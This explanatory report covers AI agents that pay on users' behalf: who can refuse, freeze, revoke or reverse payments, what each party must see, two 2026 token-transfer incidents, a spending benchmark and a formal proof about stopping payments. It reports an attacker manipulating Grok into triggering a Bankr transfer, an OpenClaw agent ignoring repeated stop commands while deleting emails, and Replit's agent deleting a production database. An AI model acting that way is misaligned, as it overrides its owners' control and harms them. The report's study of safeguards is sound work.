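# Who can halt an AI agent's payments, and what the power to halt costs in privacy

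## How an AI agent pays, who can stop the payment and who can see it

In payments, an AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out purchases or transfers with the money of a person or firm (the user), often without asking before each one. Several companies stand between the user's request and the seller's account, including the operator of the AI platform, a wallet provider, a card network, a bank and sometimes the issuer of a digital dollar. Each can stop a payment, and a government can order most of them to do so. To stop a payment, a company must first know something about it. It is unsettled who should have the power to stop an agent's spending and how much they should be able to see.

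Payment by AI agents is new. PYMNTS's *AI Travel Agents Give Hotels a New Guest to Impress* (2026) describes travelers who already use agents to search for, compare and book hotel stays. Gibson (2026), in *Mastercard and Trip.com add agentic commerce in travel*, reported on a demonstration in which Trip.com's agent, TripGenie, searches, books and pays. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, found that the payment companies are moving quickly while many consumers hesitate to let agents spend their money. According to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a law firm's notes on a June meeting of practitioners, OpenAI had by then withdrawn its checkout pilot. x402, an open protocol by which an agent pays for a web request, had reportedly carried more than 150 million transactions, but volumes had tapered off,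 and participants wondered whether incentives had produced the early numbers.

### Intent, authorization and settlement

A user might ask an agent to book one night in a hotel for no more than $200. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), divides such a payment into three layers.

In the intent layer, the agent turns the user's wish into a structured request, such as a booking for a particular hotel, date and price. The AI model is probabilistic, so the same instruction can lead to different hotels on different days. The authorization layer checks the request against fixed rules, including spending limits, fraud and sanctions checks, and the terms of any mandate, which is a signed, machine-readable statement of what the user allows the agent to buy. If the request fails, it is returned to the agent or cancelled.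 If it passes, the settlement layer makes the payment, which is then final.

Davidovic and Tourpe offer this as a design principle, to keep unpredictable reasoning away from irreversible payments. They do not claim that every existing system follows it, and they place x402 in more than one layer. Still, the layers sort the parties well enough. The user and the AI platform work in the intent layer. Wallet providers, card networks and the bank that issued the card do most of their checking in the authorization layer. Blockchains and the systems that move money between banks belong to the settlement layer.

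### The booking by card

The user types the request into an AI platform. The platform's operator learns the city, the dates, the budget and anything else the user mentions, which is more than anyone else will learn. The services behind an agent may also need bank logins, card numbers or wallet keys, which Davidovic and Tourpe think creates a highly concentrated point of vulnerability. The operator can halt the booking at this stage by switching the agent off. The user can also tell the agent to stop, but the agent may not obey.

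Next the agent gives the hotel a means of payment. In newer systems this is a token that stands for the user's card, so the agent never handles the card number. The hotel learns the guest's name and dates, as it would from any guest, and it can turn the agent away. Some participants at Clifford Chance's roundtable expected sellers, more than consumers, to decide which agents may buy.

The hotel passes the charge to its acquirer, the bank or processor that handles its card payments. The acquirer sends it through a card network such as Visa to the card-issuing bank. These companies ordinarily see the seller, the amount, the time and the card or token. They do not see the conversation that led to the booking. The card-issuing bank also has the user's legal identity and past spending on file, and it makes the final decision to approve or decline the payment. To decide, it relies on fraud models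 designed around human behavior. A model that treats automated behavior as suspicious will also flag ordinary agent purchases, and the roundtable participants saw no satisfactory fix for this.

If the bank approves, the $200 moves to the acquirer and on to the hotel.

### The same booking in stablecoins

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. Its balances are recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger where many computers add entries that none of them can simply erase. Paying a hotel with a stablecoin through x402 would be unusual, but the steps would be the same. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the protocol's designers had small, frequent payments in mind, such as a charge for a single data request.

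The agent's operator learns the same information as before. The hotel's server answers the booking request with a price, the token it accepts and an address to pay. The agent's wallet then signs a message authorizing a transfer of 200 USDC, Circle's dollar stablecoin. Another company, the facilitator, submits the signed message to the blockchain and pays the network's fee, according to *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026).

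The wallet is the first new place where a payment can be stopped. In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments by agents, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) sort spending controls by where they take effect: in a program between the agent and the funds, in an allowance on the token, or in the wallet's own code. A company that manages the wallet's key can also refuse to sign a payment. It sees the addresses and amounts, and it may know who the user is. A user who holds the only key doesn't need such a company's approval, but can't ask one for help either.

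The facilitator can decline to submit the payment, but that may not stop it, because in some of the designs that Zhang and colleagues survey the agent submits its own transactions. Each x402 payment carries a web address, a description and a reason, and *Hardening x402* (2026) points out that all three travel in plain text to the seller's server and to the facilitator before any money moves. A careless agent could write the guest's name or the purpose of the trip into the description.

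The last step is the token's contract, the program on the blockchain that moves the balance from one address to another. Circle can blacklist an address, after which the contract blocks transfers to and from it. This happens in the settlement layer, which in Davidovic and Tourpe's scheme would simply execute instructions. Circle can read the ledger like anyone else, but it has names for only some of the addresses, such as those of customers who register to redeem USDC for dollars.

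### Why only the card payment can come back

Settlement is the point at which a payment is complete and its sender can no longer cancel it. The stablecoin booking reaches that point when the ledger records the transfer. The payment processor Stripe tells sellers in its *Stablecoin Payments* terms that nobody can cancel, change or reverse a transaction after it is submitted, and that there is no dispute procedure. Circle likewise states in its user terms that it cannot reverse or recall a transfer. The hotel may choose to send a refund, but the user has no way to force one through the payment system.

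A card payment also settles, but a second procedure can return the money. It works because the hotel has an account with an acquirer and a contract that lets the acquirer take money out of it. According to Visa's guidelines for merchants, the user complains to the card-issuing bank, which may ask for a detailed explanation. If a right to dispute exists, the bank sends the transaction back to the acquirer, which deducts the amount from the hotel's account. The hotel can contest this with evidence. If it fails, it bears the loss, and if its account is empty, the acquirer must cover the sum. No company in the stablecoin path has promised to cover the sum if the hotel can't.

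Even a16z crypto, which invests in stablecoins, concedes the point in *Agentic commerce won't kill cards, but it will open a gap*, using almost the same example of an agent that books a room nothing like its listing. A card offers credit and a right to dispute the charge, whereas stablecoins, according to the article, "can move money" but "cannot yet do the rest."

In the United States, a cardholder has 60 days from the first statement showing a charge to dispute it. The FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, notes that the law protects credit cards better than debit cards. To dispute a charge, the user must give a name, an account number, the amount, the date and an explanation, so getting money back means telling the bank more about the purchase than it already knew. The FTC also explains that a wrong amount or an unauthorized charge counts as a billing error under the Fair Credit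 Billing Act, but a complaint about quality does not. Visa's own rules are broader and allow disputes over services that are defective or not as described. If the customer has passed Visa's online identity check, the seller is protected from certain fraud claims.

When an agent makes a purchase, it can be harder to decide whether the user authorized it. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight exactly to specification but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition and that the purchase was therefore never authorized, but a bank might not accept that argument.

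When a payment cannot be reversed, any protection has to act before it settles. Davidovic and Tourpe see this as a strong case for "kill switches," mechanisms that interrupt an agent's payments in advance. They also warn that a badly designed switch can become a single point of failure, or a tool for an attacker who wants to shut payments down.

### Refusal, freeze, revocation and reversal

People use "stopping a payment" for four different acts, and the hotel booking separates them.

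A *refusal* stops one payment and changes nothing else. If an agent with a $200 limit tries to book a $202 room, the wallet or the bank refuses the payment, and the agent may try a cheaper room a second later. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable gave nearly the same example, in pounds, as a reason to doubt that agents will always stay within their mandates.

A *freeze* leaves money or spending authority in place but makes it unusable until someone lifts the freeze. Suppose the agent has made three bookings that the user never wanted, and the bank freezes the card. No new charge goes through, whether from the agent or from the user at a supermarket, but the user still owns the money in the account. OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, similarly defines blocked property as frozen and "not seized". The owner keeps title but may not use the property without permission.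 OFAC also distinguishes blocking from rejecting. A shipping company has to keep a package that sanctions require it to block, but it may send a rejected package back. Likewise, the user could spend the $200 elsewhere after a rejection but not after a block.

A freeze can be lifted, but it may not be. Circle's user terms allow it to freeze USDC permanently at addresses it holds for its customers. An AI agent cannot own assets under existing law, as the roundtable notes point out, and *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) adds that the legal principal remains a person or an institution, whatever the software does. A freeze aimed at an agent therefore always affects somebody's money or authority that somebody gave.

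*Revocation* is narrower and permanent. It withdraws the agent's authority to spend, for instance by cancelling the token that stands for the card. The user can still pay with the card, but the agent cannot use it again unless the user grants it new authority.

*Reversal* returns money after settlement, which neither a freeze nor a revocation does. If the agent has already sent 200 USDC to a hotel that does not exist, revoking its authority only prevents further payments. Circle could block the fraudster's address, but the money would stay there instead of returning to the user. Everything else at that address would be stuck too, because Circle can block an address but not individual tokens, according to its access-denial policy.

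### What the holder of a freeze has to see

Privacy in payments means different things depending on who is looking.

Card payments are private from the public because nobody publishes card statements. On a blockchain, anyone can read the transfer of 200 USDC, and *A402* (2026) lists this exposure among the main weaknesses of x402. The same article notes that blockchain assets belong to cryptographic keys and not to named people, so a stranger sees an address where a bank would see a customer. This protection is weak, because the hotel knows both its guest's name and the address that paid. If the agent pays for everything from that address, the hotel can look up the guest's other purchases.

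Privacy from the other companies in the payment is a separate matter, which depends on what the hotel, the acquirer or the facilitator learns while doing its work. Even if the ledger entry were hidden, the facilitator could still read a description it receives in plain text.

Another kind of privacy is privacy from whoever can freeze payments. A bank that keeps its customers' data from the public and advertisers may still read all of it, and uses some of that data to decide which payments to stop.

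This last kind is the hardest to combine with a freeze. Whoever imposes a freeze needs something to block, such as an account, an address or a key, and a reason to block it. A privacy measure may hide either. If the agent pays each hotel from a fresh address, an observer cannot tell that two payments come from the same person, a property called unlinkability. Blocking yesterday's address then does not stop today's payment. The Clifford Chance notes mention that software can create millions of wallets in seconds, and *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* warns that one economic operator may control many paying wallets at once. A reason to block can be just as hard to find. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that an x402 payment looks like any other USDC transfer of its type on the ledger, so an issuer that wanted to freeze only agents' spending could not identify it from the ledger alone.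 If the amounts are hidden too, the issuer cannot apply a rule about large payments.

The roundtable participants described a clash between the privacy norms of internet culture and the identification requirements of banking. How much of this clash is unavoidable depends on the minimum identifying information a freeze requires, which varies with who holds the power to freeze.

### Five questions for every case

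Five questions make the holders comparable. A sanctions block by OFAC, the most formal freeze in the American system, shows how they work.

1. Who can stop the payment? OFAC decides whose property to block, but the bank, company or other US person that holds the property has to carry out the block.
2. What exactly stops? Every transfer of the blocked property and every other dealing in it. An order to cancel one hotel booking would be far smaller.
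3. On what grounds? The owner is on a sanctions list, or belongs to a category that the sanctions cover, such as companies at least half owned by blocked persons. The purchase itself may be entirely ordinary.
4. What must the party stopping it be able to see? The bank has to know who owns the money, directly or through a company. The freeze then produces a disclosure of its own, because the bank must report it within 10 business days and, as OFAC specifies, attach supporting documents such as payment instructions and invoices.
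5. How does the user get the stop lifted? The owner can apply for a license to use the money, and OFAC decides case by case.

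## Two agents that gave money away, and a test of how well agents spend

The argument for letting someone halt an agent rests partly on what agents have already done with money. In 2026 two agents sent away tokens worth six figures, one by mistake and the other because an attacker had manipulated it. That November, an agent-payment company published a test of how well 12 AI models spend a client's money.

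### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the AI agent Lobstar Wilde with OpenClaw, a framework for running agents. On February 20, 2026, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash wrote on X that he had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the coin of the Solana blockchain. Its task was to turn this into $1 million. Strangers then created LOBSTAR, a memecoin (a token whose price depends mostly on attention), and put 5% of the supply in the agent's wallet. The agent repeatedly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sent it to people who begged for money on X.

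The operator, who writes as pashpashpash, gives the fullest account of what happened next in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent crashed because the name of a software tool exceeded a 200-character limit, and it did nothing for more than six hours. Pash could not reload the conversation, so he started a new one. The agent still had its files and could read its old messages, but its notes did not mention the tokens that strangers had given it. Soon afterwards, a man on X asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, checked its balance only after the purchase, and found 52 million tokens. It assumed it had just bought them all and sent them to the man. Pash valued them at roughly $450,000, about 1,400 times what the man had asked for.

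Other estimates are lower. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a log of AI incidents, gives $441,000, and the crypto news site ForkLog gives about $250,000. The recipient sold all the tokens within about fifteen minutes, reportedly for only around $40,000. The price was probably so low because the market was too thin to absorb that many tokens at once.

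Pash was the person best placed to stop the transfer, but he learned of it only when people on X began tagging him. SolanaFloor reports that he had focused less on guardrails than on giving the agent desires and autonomy, and he mentions no spending limit or approval step in his own account of what happened.

It seems that nobody could have frozen the tokens once they had left the wallet. A Solana token can have a freeze authority, a key that lets its holder lock the token in any account, according to documentation from the software company Helius. Circle keeps this key for USDC. Helius advises creators of memecoins to give up the key at launch, because a creator who kept it could sell tokens and then stop the buyers from reselling them. Cyberscope, a firm that scans tokens for such risks, lists the freeze authority of a LOBSTAR token from about that time as revoked.

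Even if someone had held the key, they would have had fifteen minutes to act and no obvious grounds for doing so. The man had asked for money in public, and the owner's own agent had sent it. His story may have been false, but it was just as doubtful when the intended gift was $320. The keyholder would have needed the agent's logs, which Pash had, to tell whether the gift was accidental or extravagant.

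A freeze before the transfer could still have helped, and Pash could have imposed one after the crash. Instead, he restarted the agent with full access to the wallet and told it to carry on. If he had frozen its spending until he had compared the wallet with the agent's notes, he would probably have noticed the 52 million tokens.

Pash did not end up poorer. The tokens had cost him nothing, and the story attracted traders to LOBSTAR. Their fees went into the agent's wallet, which held more than $300,000 by the end of the day. Some traders wondered whether the episode was a publicity stunt. The blockchain confirms the transfer and the sale, but the explanation depends on Pash's word.

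### The Grok and Bankr transfer

Bankr is a bot that manages crypto wallets and launches tokens for people who write to it on X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) reports that on March 7, 2025, a user asked Grok to name a new token and launched it through Bankr as DebtReliefBot (DRB). Trading fees from the token went to Grok's wallet. Later that day, another user manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ETH (the Ethereum blockchain's coin) of those fees. Bankr then stopped responding to Grok. Within a week, the wallet had collected more than $600,000 in further fees.

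ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* also reports the block but gives a different reason, that Grok had helped create 17 tokens. The block effectively froze Grok's wallet. To impose it, Bankr needed to know only which account a command came from, not who would receive the money or why.

This freeze ended by accident. Bankr's founder, 0xDeployer, said the developers had dropped the block when they rewrote the bot, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. On May 4, 2026, an attacker's message caused Grok to produce output that Bankr treated as a payment command, and Bankr sent the attacker 3 billion DRB from Grok's wallet. BeInCrypto puts the loss at roughly $150,000 and the value at the time of the transfer at about $174,000, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives about $200,000. The attacker quickly moved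 the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and his X profile disappeared within minutes.

Bankr says that it holds neither the money nor the keys, and that whoever controls an X account controls the attached wallet. But the tokens could not move until Bankr's software acted on the command, so Bankr could have refused it, as it would have a year earlier. xAI could perhaps have stopped Grok's account from posting, but according to 0xDeployer nobody at xAI administered the wallet. The wallet seems to have had no owner in the usual sense who might have set a limit or noticed the loss.

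After the transfer, there were good grounds for a freeze, since this was a theft and the receiving address was public, but it would have had to catch the tokens before the attacker sold them. Most of the money was returned without a freeze, 80% of it according to 0xDeployer. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, replied that the attacker had offered this only after the community obtained his personal details. If that is right, the victims got their money back by exposing the thief's identity themselves, with no bank or court to decide who could see it. The remaining fifth, worth $30,000 to $40,000 depending on the valuation, was still in dispute. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker kept some tokens as an informal reward for finding the flaw.

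This dependence on goodwill and pressure also exists outside crypto. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database. Replit's chief executive publicly promised the affected user a refund, though apparently under no obligation to do so.

Bankr has since added a stricter block on Grok. It also points owners to a switch they can use in advance to stop the bot from acting on replies on X.

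### Caps and freezes compared

A cap set in advance would have dealt with both transfers better than a freeze, because it works without anyone noticing a problem.

If Pash had limited each gift to $500, the agent's usual gifts of about $300 would still have gone through, as would the $500 payments it made later that day to strangers who completed small tasks for it. The transfer of 52 million tokens would have failed on any valuation, since even the recipient's $40,000 was 80 times the cap. In Grok's case, with a limit of $1,000 a day, the attacker would have needed five months to take $150,000, long enough for someone to notice and freeze the wallet. CryptoSlate says more cautiously that a ceiling per action or per day could have reduced or blocked the transfer, depending on how the owner set it.

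Such caps are hard to program. Both wallets sent tokens whose dollar value kept changing. At Pash's valuation, $320 bought about 37,000 LOBSTAR, but the price soon rose until the tokens he had lost were worth almost $550,000. A cap in dollars therefore needs a reliable price, and in a thin market someone might be able to push the price down to get a larger transfer under the cap. The right cap also depends on the agent's job. Pash's agent was supposed to trade with $50,000, and a $500 limit on every transaction would have made that very difficult. He would have needed separate limits for trades and gifts. One way to do this is to allow large sums only to approved recipients, and to check this in ordinary code outside the AI model, as CryptoSlate recommends.

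A cap on each transfer also doesn't limit the number of transfers. An agent stuck in a loop could give away $450,000 in 900 gifts of $500. A cap on the daily total would limit the loss, and a freeze would let someone stop the agent after the third gift, though it wouldn't stop payments already in progress.

Enforcing a cap takes less information than most freezes do. The enforcer has to see the amount and, for a daily limit, a running total, but doesn't need the recipient's name or the purpose of the payment. If the cap is too low, the user who set it can raise it without persuading a bank or an issuer that the payment is legitimate.

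Hua and colleagues class a cap on each payment as a rule that software can check from a record of the agent's actions. Their example of a rule that needs interpretation is "Never send money to people I don't like." They propose that the company providing an agent promise to keep such rules and back the promise with a deposit, which pays the user if the agent breaks one. In tests on three existing benchmarks, which covered many kinds of misconduct, not just those involving payments, their system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. When they added more structured records of what the user had authorized, the figure rose to 79.8%. To settle a claim, the provider must show an independent verifier the agent's log, which may contain private data, whereas a wallet can enforce a cap before payment without such a log.

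### The Agent Money Benchmark

Two incidents on X, both involving memecoins, show that an agent can lose a large sum in a single step. They don't show how often this happens, because there is no count of the agents that handled money without trouble, or of the losses that nobody made public. Neither agent was buying anything when it lost the money. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested purchases directly.

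Each of 12 AI models got a small budget to buy data for a client. In 80 payment tasks the sellers were simulated, and 26 of these tasks were built mainly around dishonest offers. To answer 76 research questions, the models bought live data on subjects such as stocks, crypto prices and prediction markets. Both parts used real money, and every data purchase settled in USDC through x402.

Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 79 of the 80 payment tasks and made no payment or budget errors. Nine of the 12 models fell for a seller's trap at least once, including Fable and Gemini, which each accepted one wrong delivery. The most successful trap was a request to pay again for data the model had already bought, and models paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of these requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine.

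| Model | Payment tasks passed (of 80) | Adversarial tasks passed (of 26) | Estimated waste per $100 | Part of the waste from runs with payment errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 25 | $21.0 | $0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 25 | $26.2 | $0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 26 | $32.9 | $0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 7 | $58.4 | $15.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 2 | $70.8 | $25.2 |

Estimated waste ran from $21.0 per $100 for Fable to $70.8 for Luna, the lowest and highest of the 12. These figures are easy to misread as money lost to bad sellers. Chen and colleagues define the cost of a task as what the model paid for data plus the price of inference, the computing needed to run the model. If a model fails a payment task, the whole cost counts as waste. On a research question the waste is proportional to the points missed, so an answer that scores 80 out of 100 wastes 20% of its cost.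 Dividing the wasted cost by the total cost gives one share for payment tasks, $r_P$, and another for research, $r_F$. The overall figure assumes that the client spends half of each $100 on each kind of work:

$$W = 50\,r_P + 50\,r_F$$

For Fable, $r_P$ is 2.7% and $r_F$ is 39.2%, which gives about $1.40 of waste on payments and $19.60 on research. Only about 15 cents of the $50 for research bought data, and the rest paid for computing. Most of the $21 in total waste therefore came from running an expensive model that gave imperfect answers, and freezing its payments to sellers would not have saved that money. This is also why GPT-6 Astra, which passed every adversarial task, is rated more wasteful than Opus.

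Payment errors added nothing to the waste of five models but as much as $27.0 per $100 to that of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The amount attributed to payment errors overstates what the sellers took. In one task with a budget of $0.024, a seller asked both Opus and Sonnet to pay again for a company filing they had already bought. Sonnet paid the extra $0.001. Opus refused and bought the filing from another seller for $0.010. Sonnet spent less in total, $0.013 against Opus's $0.022, but it failed the task, so the entire cost of its run, including the computing, counted as money lost.

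A bank or an issuer probably would not have caught Sonnet's mistake, because the payment was a tenth of a cent, went to a seller the agent had used before, and left nearly half the budget unspent. A cap would also have let it through. On one research question, DeepSeek V4 Pro spent $0.060 on eight purchases and never submitted an answer, but anyone watching the payments would have seen a customer buying data.

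The failure rates can't be applied to ordinary shopping, because Chen and colleagues designed the traps, kept the budgets small and scored only one run per model on each task. They also work for BlockRun, which calls itself "the payment rail for AI" and operates the gateway they used to run the models. The company stands to gain if customers believe that agents can spend safely with the right checks, which the paper recommends. However, the company has published its results and examples, and most of the models did poorly.

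Before each payment, the two recommended checks compare the quote with the seller's listed price and search earlier receipts for the same item. Repeat charges and prices above the list accounted for 112 of the 141 times that a trap worked, so these checks could have prevented most of them. They require more information than a cap because they use details of the purchase as well as the amount. But the software can run in the user's own wallet, so neither the bank nor the stablecoin issuer has to see the receipts.

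## The TrustBound proof: what must hold before payments have really stopped

A freeze does not recall payments that are already on their way. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a payment service must do before anyone can truthfully say that an agent's payments have stopped. The four independent researchers published the result in November, with a proof written in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step.

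In the paper's example, a travel business has one AI agent for flights and another for hotels. The hotel agent asks to pay $200 for a room. The business's own payment service approves the request and passes it to a payment provider, the outside company that makes the charge. The request times out without a reply, and the business pauses the hotel agent. The payment may still be in the provider's queue and go through minutes later, or it may already have gone through, with only the reply lost.

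Before closing the books on the trip, the business has to know which payments happened and whether any more can still happen under authority it granted earlier. Knowing one doesn't settle the other. If the provider promised that nothing was left in its queue, the business still wouldn't know whether it had paid the hotel. A list of the charges so far wouldn't rule out another one tomorrow.

Real providers leave their customers with the same uncertainty. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers that after a broken connection they might not know whether Stripe received or carried out a request. For the first 24 hours, they can safely repeat it with the same idempotency key, a label Stripe uses to recognize repeats. After that, they should stop retrying and look up what happened. Stripe also tries to repair failed operations after an outage, but doesn't guarantee it can resolve them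 all.

Some agents don't pause when told to. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a Meta alignment director whose OpenClaw agent began deleting her emails and ignored her repeated commands to stop. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Nandi and colleagues start from the easier case, in which the pause works, and show that it isn't enough to ensure that payments have stopped.

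### Four lists, one switch and five actions

In the model, one trusted payment service holds the credentials for the provider, and the agents can only send it requests. The business groups payments into an *epoch*, whose scope it fixes in advance. An epoch might cover all the payments for one trip. Each payment has its own identity, such as a unique number.

Four lists of identities, all empty at the start, and one switch describe the state of the epoch:

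- $J$, the journal, lists the payments that the service has recorded.
- $I$ lists the payments that have ever received authority to go ahead.
- $R$ lists the outstanding rights, meaning payments that could still happen. A request that is already with the provider belongs here.
- $E$ lists the effects, meaning payments that the provider has made. The service can't observe this list directly and depends on the provider's reports.
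- $F$ is the admission fence, which starts as false (open). Once it is true (closed), the service records no new payments and grants no new authority.

Only five actions can change this state.

| Action | Condition | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Record $i$ | Fence open, $i$ not in $J$ | Adds $i$ to $J$ |
| Grant $i$ | Fence open, $i$ in $J$ but not in $I$ | Adds $i$ to $I$ and $R$ |
| Deliver $i$ | $i$ in $R$ | Moves $i$ from $R$ to $E$ |
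| Cancel $i$ | None | Removes $i$ from $R$ |
| Fence | None | Closes the fence |

A payment must enter the journal before it can receive authority. Nothing ever leaves $I$, so a payment receives authority only once and can't happen twice under the same identity. Delivery doesn't depend on the fence, so the hotel payment can go through after the fence has closed.

The model has no condition for closing the fence, so the service can close it at any time and for any reason. No action reopens it, so it is more like a revocation than a freeze. A business that wanted its agents to resume booking would have to start a new epoch.

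The order of recording and granting matters because records can go missing. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) cites a language-model gateway that wrote its audit records in the background and, in its first version, silently lost some of them in production. If a payment service worked that way, money could leave without being recorded in the journal. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), another design for agents with a budget, also writes each payment to a ledger before asking the provider to act. The journal may then contain payments that never happened, which is harmless because the proof only needs it to contain every payment that did or could happen.

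### The theorem

Take any state $s$ that the epoch can reach and in which the fence is closed, and any later state $t$. Then

$$J(t) = J(s), \qquad R(t) \cup E(t) \subseteq J(s).$$

The journal no longer changes, and it contains every payment that has happened or could still happen. This alone doesn't stop the hotel payment.

For that, the service has to discharge the outstanding rights. If no payment in the journal has a right left, so that $J(s) \cap R(s) = \varnothing$, then

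$$R(t) = \varnothing, \qquad E(t) = E(s).$$

No further payment can happen, which answers the first question. The second also requires truthful reports. Suppose that, for every payment in the journal, the provider reports it as made exactly when it was made. Then

$$i \in E(t) \iff i \in J(s) \land \text{reported}(i).$$

The payments that happened are exactly the journal entries that the provider reports as made.

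At the start every list is empty, so everything in $R$ and $E$ is also in $J$. None of the five actions can change that. Recording only adds to the journal, granting adds a right only for a payment already in the journal, delivery moves a payment from $R$ to $E$, cancelling removes a right, and closing the fence changes none of the lists. Once the fence is closed, the service can neither record nor grant, so $J$ stays the same and $R$ can only shrink. If no journal entry has a right left, $R$ must be empty, because everything in $R$ is also in $J$. Delivery uses up a right, so $E$ can no longer grow.

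Meeting the conditions is harder than proving the theorem. Before the service can discharge a right, it must establish that the right can never produce another payment, either because the payment has gone through or because the authority is permanently gone. A timeout, a stopped agent or a request to cancel is not enough.

At a real provider, a completed cancellation could discharge a right. According to Stripe's *Cancel a PaymentIntent*, Stripe makes no further charges on a PaymentIntent, its record of an intended payment, once the customer's business cancels it. But the business can cancel a payment that Stripe is already processing only in rare cases, and the hotel payment may well be at that stage.

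The provider's status labels must also be interpreted carefully. *HoldSpec* (Sharma, 2026) compares how Stripe and its competitor Adyen document card holds, which reserve money without taking it. Stripe labels a hold "canceled" whether the seller cancelled it or it expired, and Adyen doesn't distinguish the two cases either. Sharma also describes a defect in which a hold closes without releasing the money, leaving the customer's balance short for a week. Nandi and colleagues therefore define a payment as final when it can have no further effect, whatever its label.

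### The flight and the hotel

Let $f$ be the flight payment and $h$ the hotel payment. The table leaves out $I$, which is the same as $J$ in every row.

| Step | $J$ | $R$ | $E$ | Fence | What the business knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flight payment goes through | $\{f\}$ | $\varnothing$ | $\{f\}$ | Open | Flight paid |
| The service records, grants and sends the hotel payment | $\{f,h\}$ | $\{h\}$ | $\{f\}$ | Open | Flight paid, hotel pending |
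| After the timeout, the business pauses the agent and closes the fence | $\{f,h\}$ | $\{h\}$ | $\{f\}$ | Closed | Flight paid, hotel unresolved |
| The provider pays the hotel, but the reply is lost | $\{f,h\}$ | $\varnothing$ | $\{f,h\}$ | Closed | Flight paid, hotel unresolved |
| The service asks the provider about every payment in the journal | $\{f,h\}$ | $\varnothing$ | $\{f,h\}$ | Closed | Flight and hotel paid |

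The business knows the same things in the third and fourth rows, but a payment could still happen only in the third. The last step, reconciliation, moves no money and only tells the business what has already happened. If the provider had cancelled the hotel payment instead, $h$ would have left $R$ without entering $E$, and the books would have closed with only the flight payment. If the hotel payment stayed in the provider's queue forever, the books would never close.

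### A closed fence with a payment still outstanding

Nandi and colleagues wrote two counterexamples in Lean to show that the conditions are necessary. In the first, the service records a payment, grants it authority and closes the fence. The provider then delivers the payment, so the money leaves even though the fence worked as intended. The same can happen with an x402 payment, because the facilitator may still submit a transfer that the agent signed before the user paused the agent. The freeze in AESP, a proposed design for agent payments, also does not affect payments that are already signed.

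*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes the same failure in Kafka, widely used software for passing data between programs. Santos-Grueiro paused a request just after Kafka had authorized it, then withdrew the permission it relied on. When the request resumed, it still wrote its data, even though every server in the test had applied the withdrawal. The fix was to block new uses of the permission and confirm the withdrawal only after earlier requests had finished.

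In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) offer an alternative to waiting by adding a second barrier at the provider, where an action takes effect. In their tests, neither cancelling a task nor retiring its authority at the source stopped an action already scheduled. With the barrier at the provider as well, the late action failed. This requires the provider's cooperation, which a travel business may not get.

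Zhu and Wang also list what common signs of a stop do not prove. When a program ends, that shows only that this one program has ended. An access token may have been used, before it was revoked, to create other credentials or start a job that no longer needs the token. If evidence is missing, their system returns "indeterminate", and waiting longer never changes that result to a success.

### A payment outside the service

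In the second counterexample, a payment bypasses the service. Suppose the hotel agent can also use a card number saved in a web browser. If it pays with that card, the payment enters $E$ but not $J$, and the theorem no longer applies.

Inspecting the journal cannot reveal a payment that bypassed the service. In a simulation, Nandi and colleagues compared two runs, one of which included such a payment. When the service read the payments it knew about, it got identical results in both runs, although the simulated provider took 200 cents in one and 300 in the other. Signed reports don't help either, because a signature shows who wrote a report but doesn't reveal omissions.

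Someone with a separate record can find the missing payment. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) tested a service through which agents had to send every action, and its 18 commands produced 18 outside effects. When the agents also had direct credentials, they produced eight more effects, all of which showed up in a comparison with the outside system's own journal. The travel business could similarly check its card statement for charges that have no journal entry. This works only if the outside record is complete, and it finds the payment too late to prevent or undo it.

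### The evaluation

Lean accepted all 14 results, eight about the model above and six about a more detailed model of the provider. In the second model, the service can create a payment object that cannot charge anyone until the service registers it, so losing the reply to the creation request does no harm. The researchers also removed eight premises one at a time, such as the rule that recording comes before granting, to test whether the proofs depended on them. Lean rejected all eight altered proofs.

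They also built the payment service in Python and ran it against a simulated provider. One test tried every order of granting, fencing, sending and observing a payment, which makes 24 orders, and the 120 orders that include a cancellation. Each order ran with a normal reply, with a lost reply, and with a request that the service abandoned before sending. Each of these ran with and without reopening the databases after every step:

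$$(24 + 120) \times 3 \times 2 = 864.$$

The service resolved 768 of these schedules and correctly left 96 unresolved, because authority was still outstanding in all 96. A service that closed every case would have failed the test.

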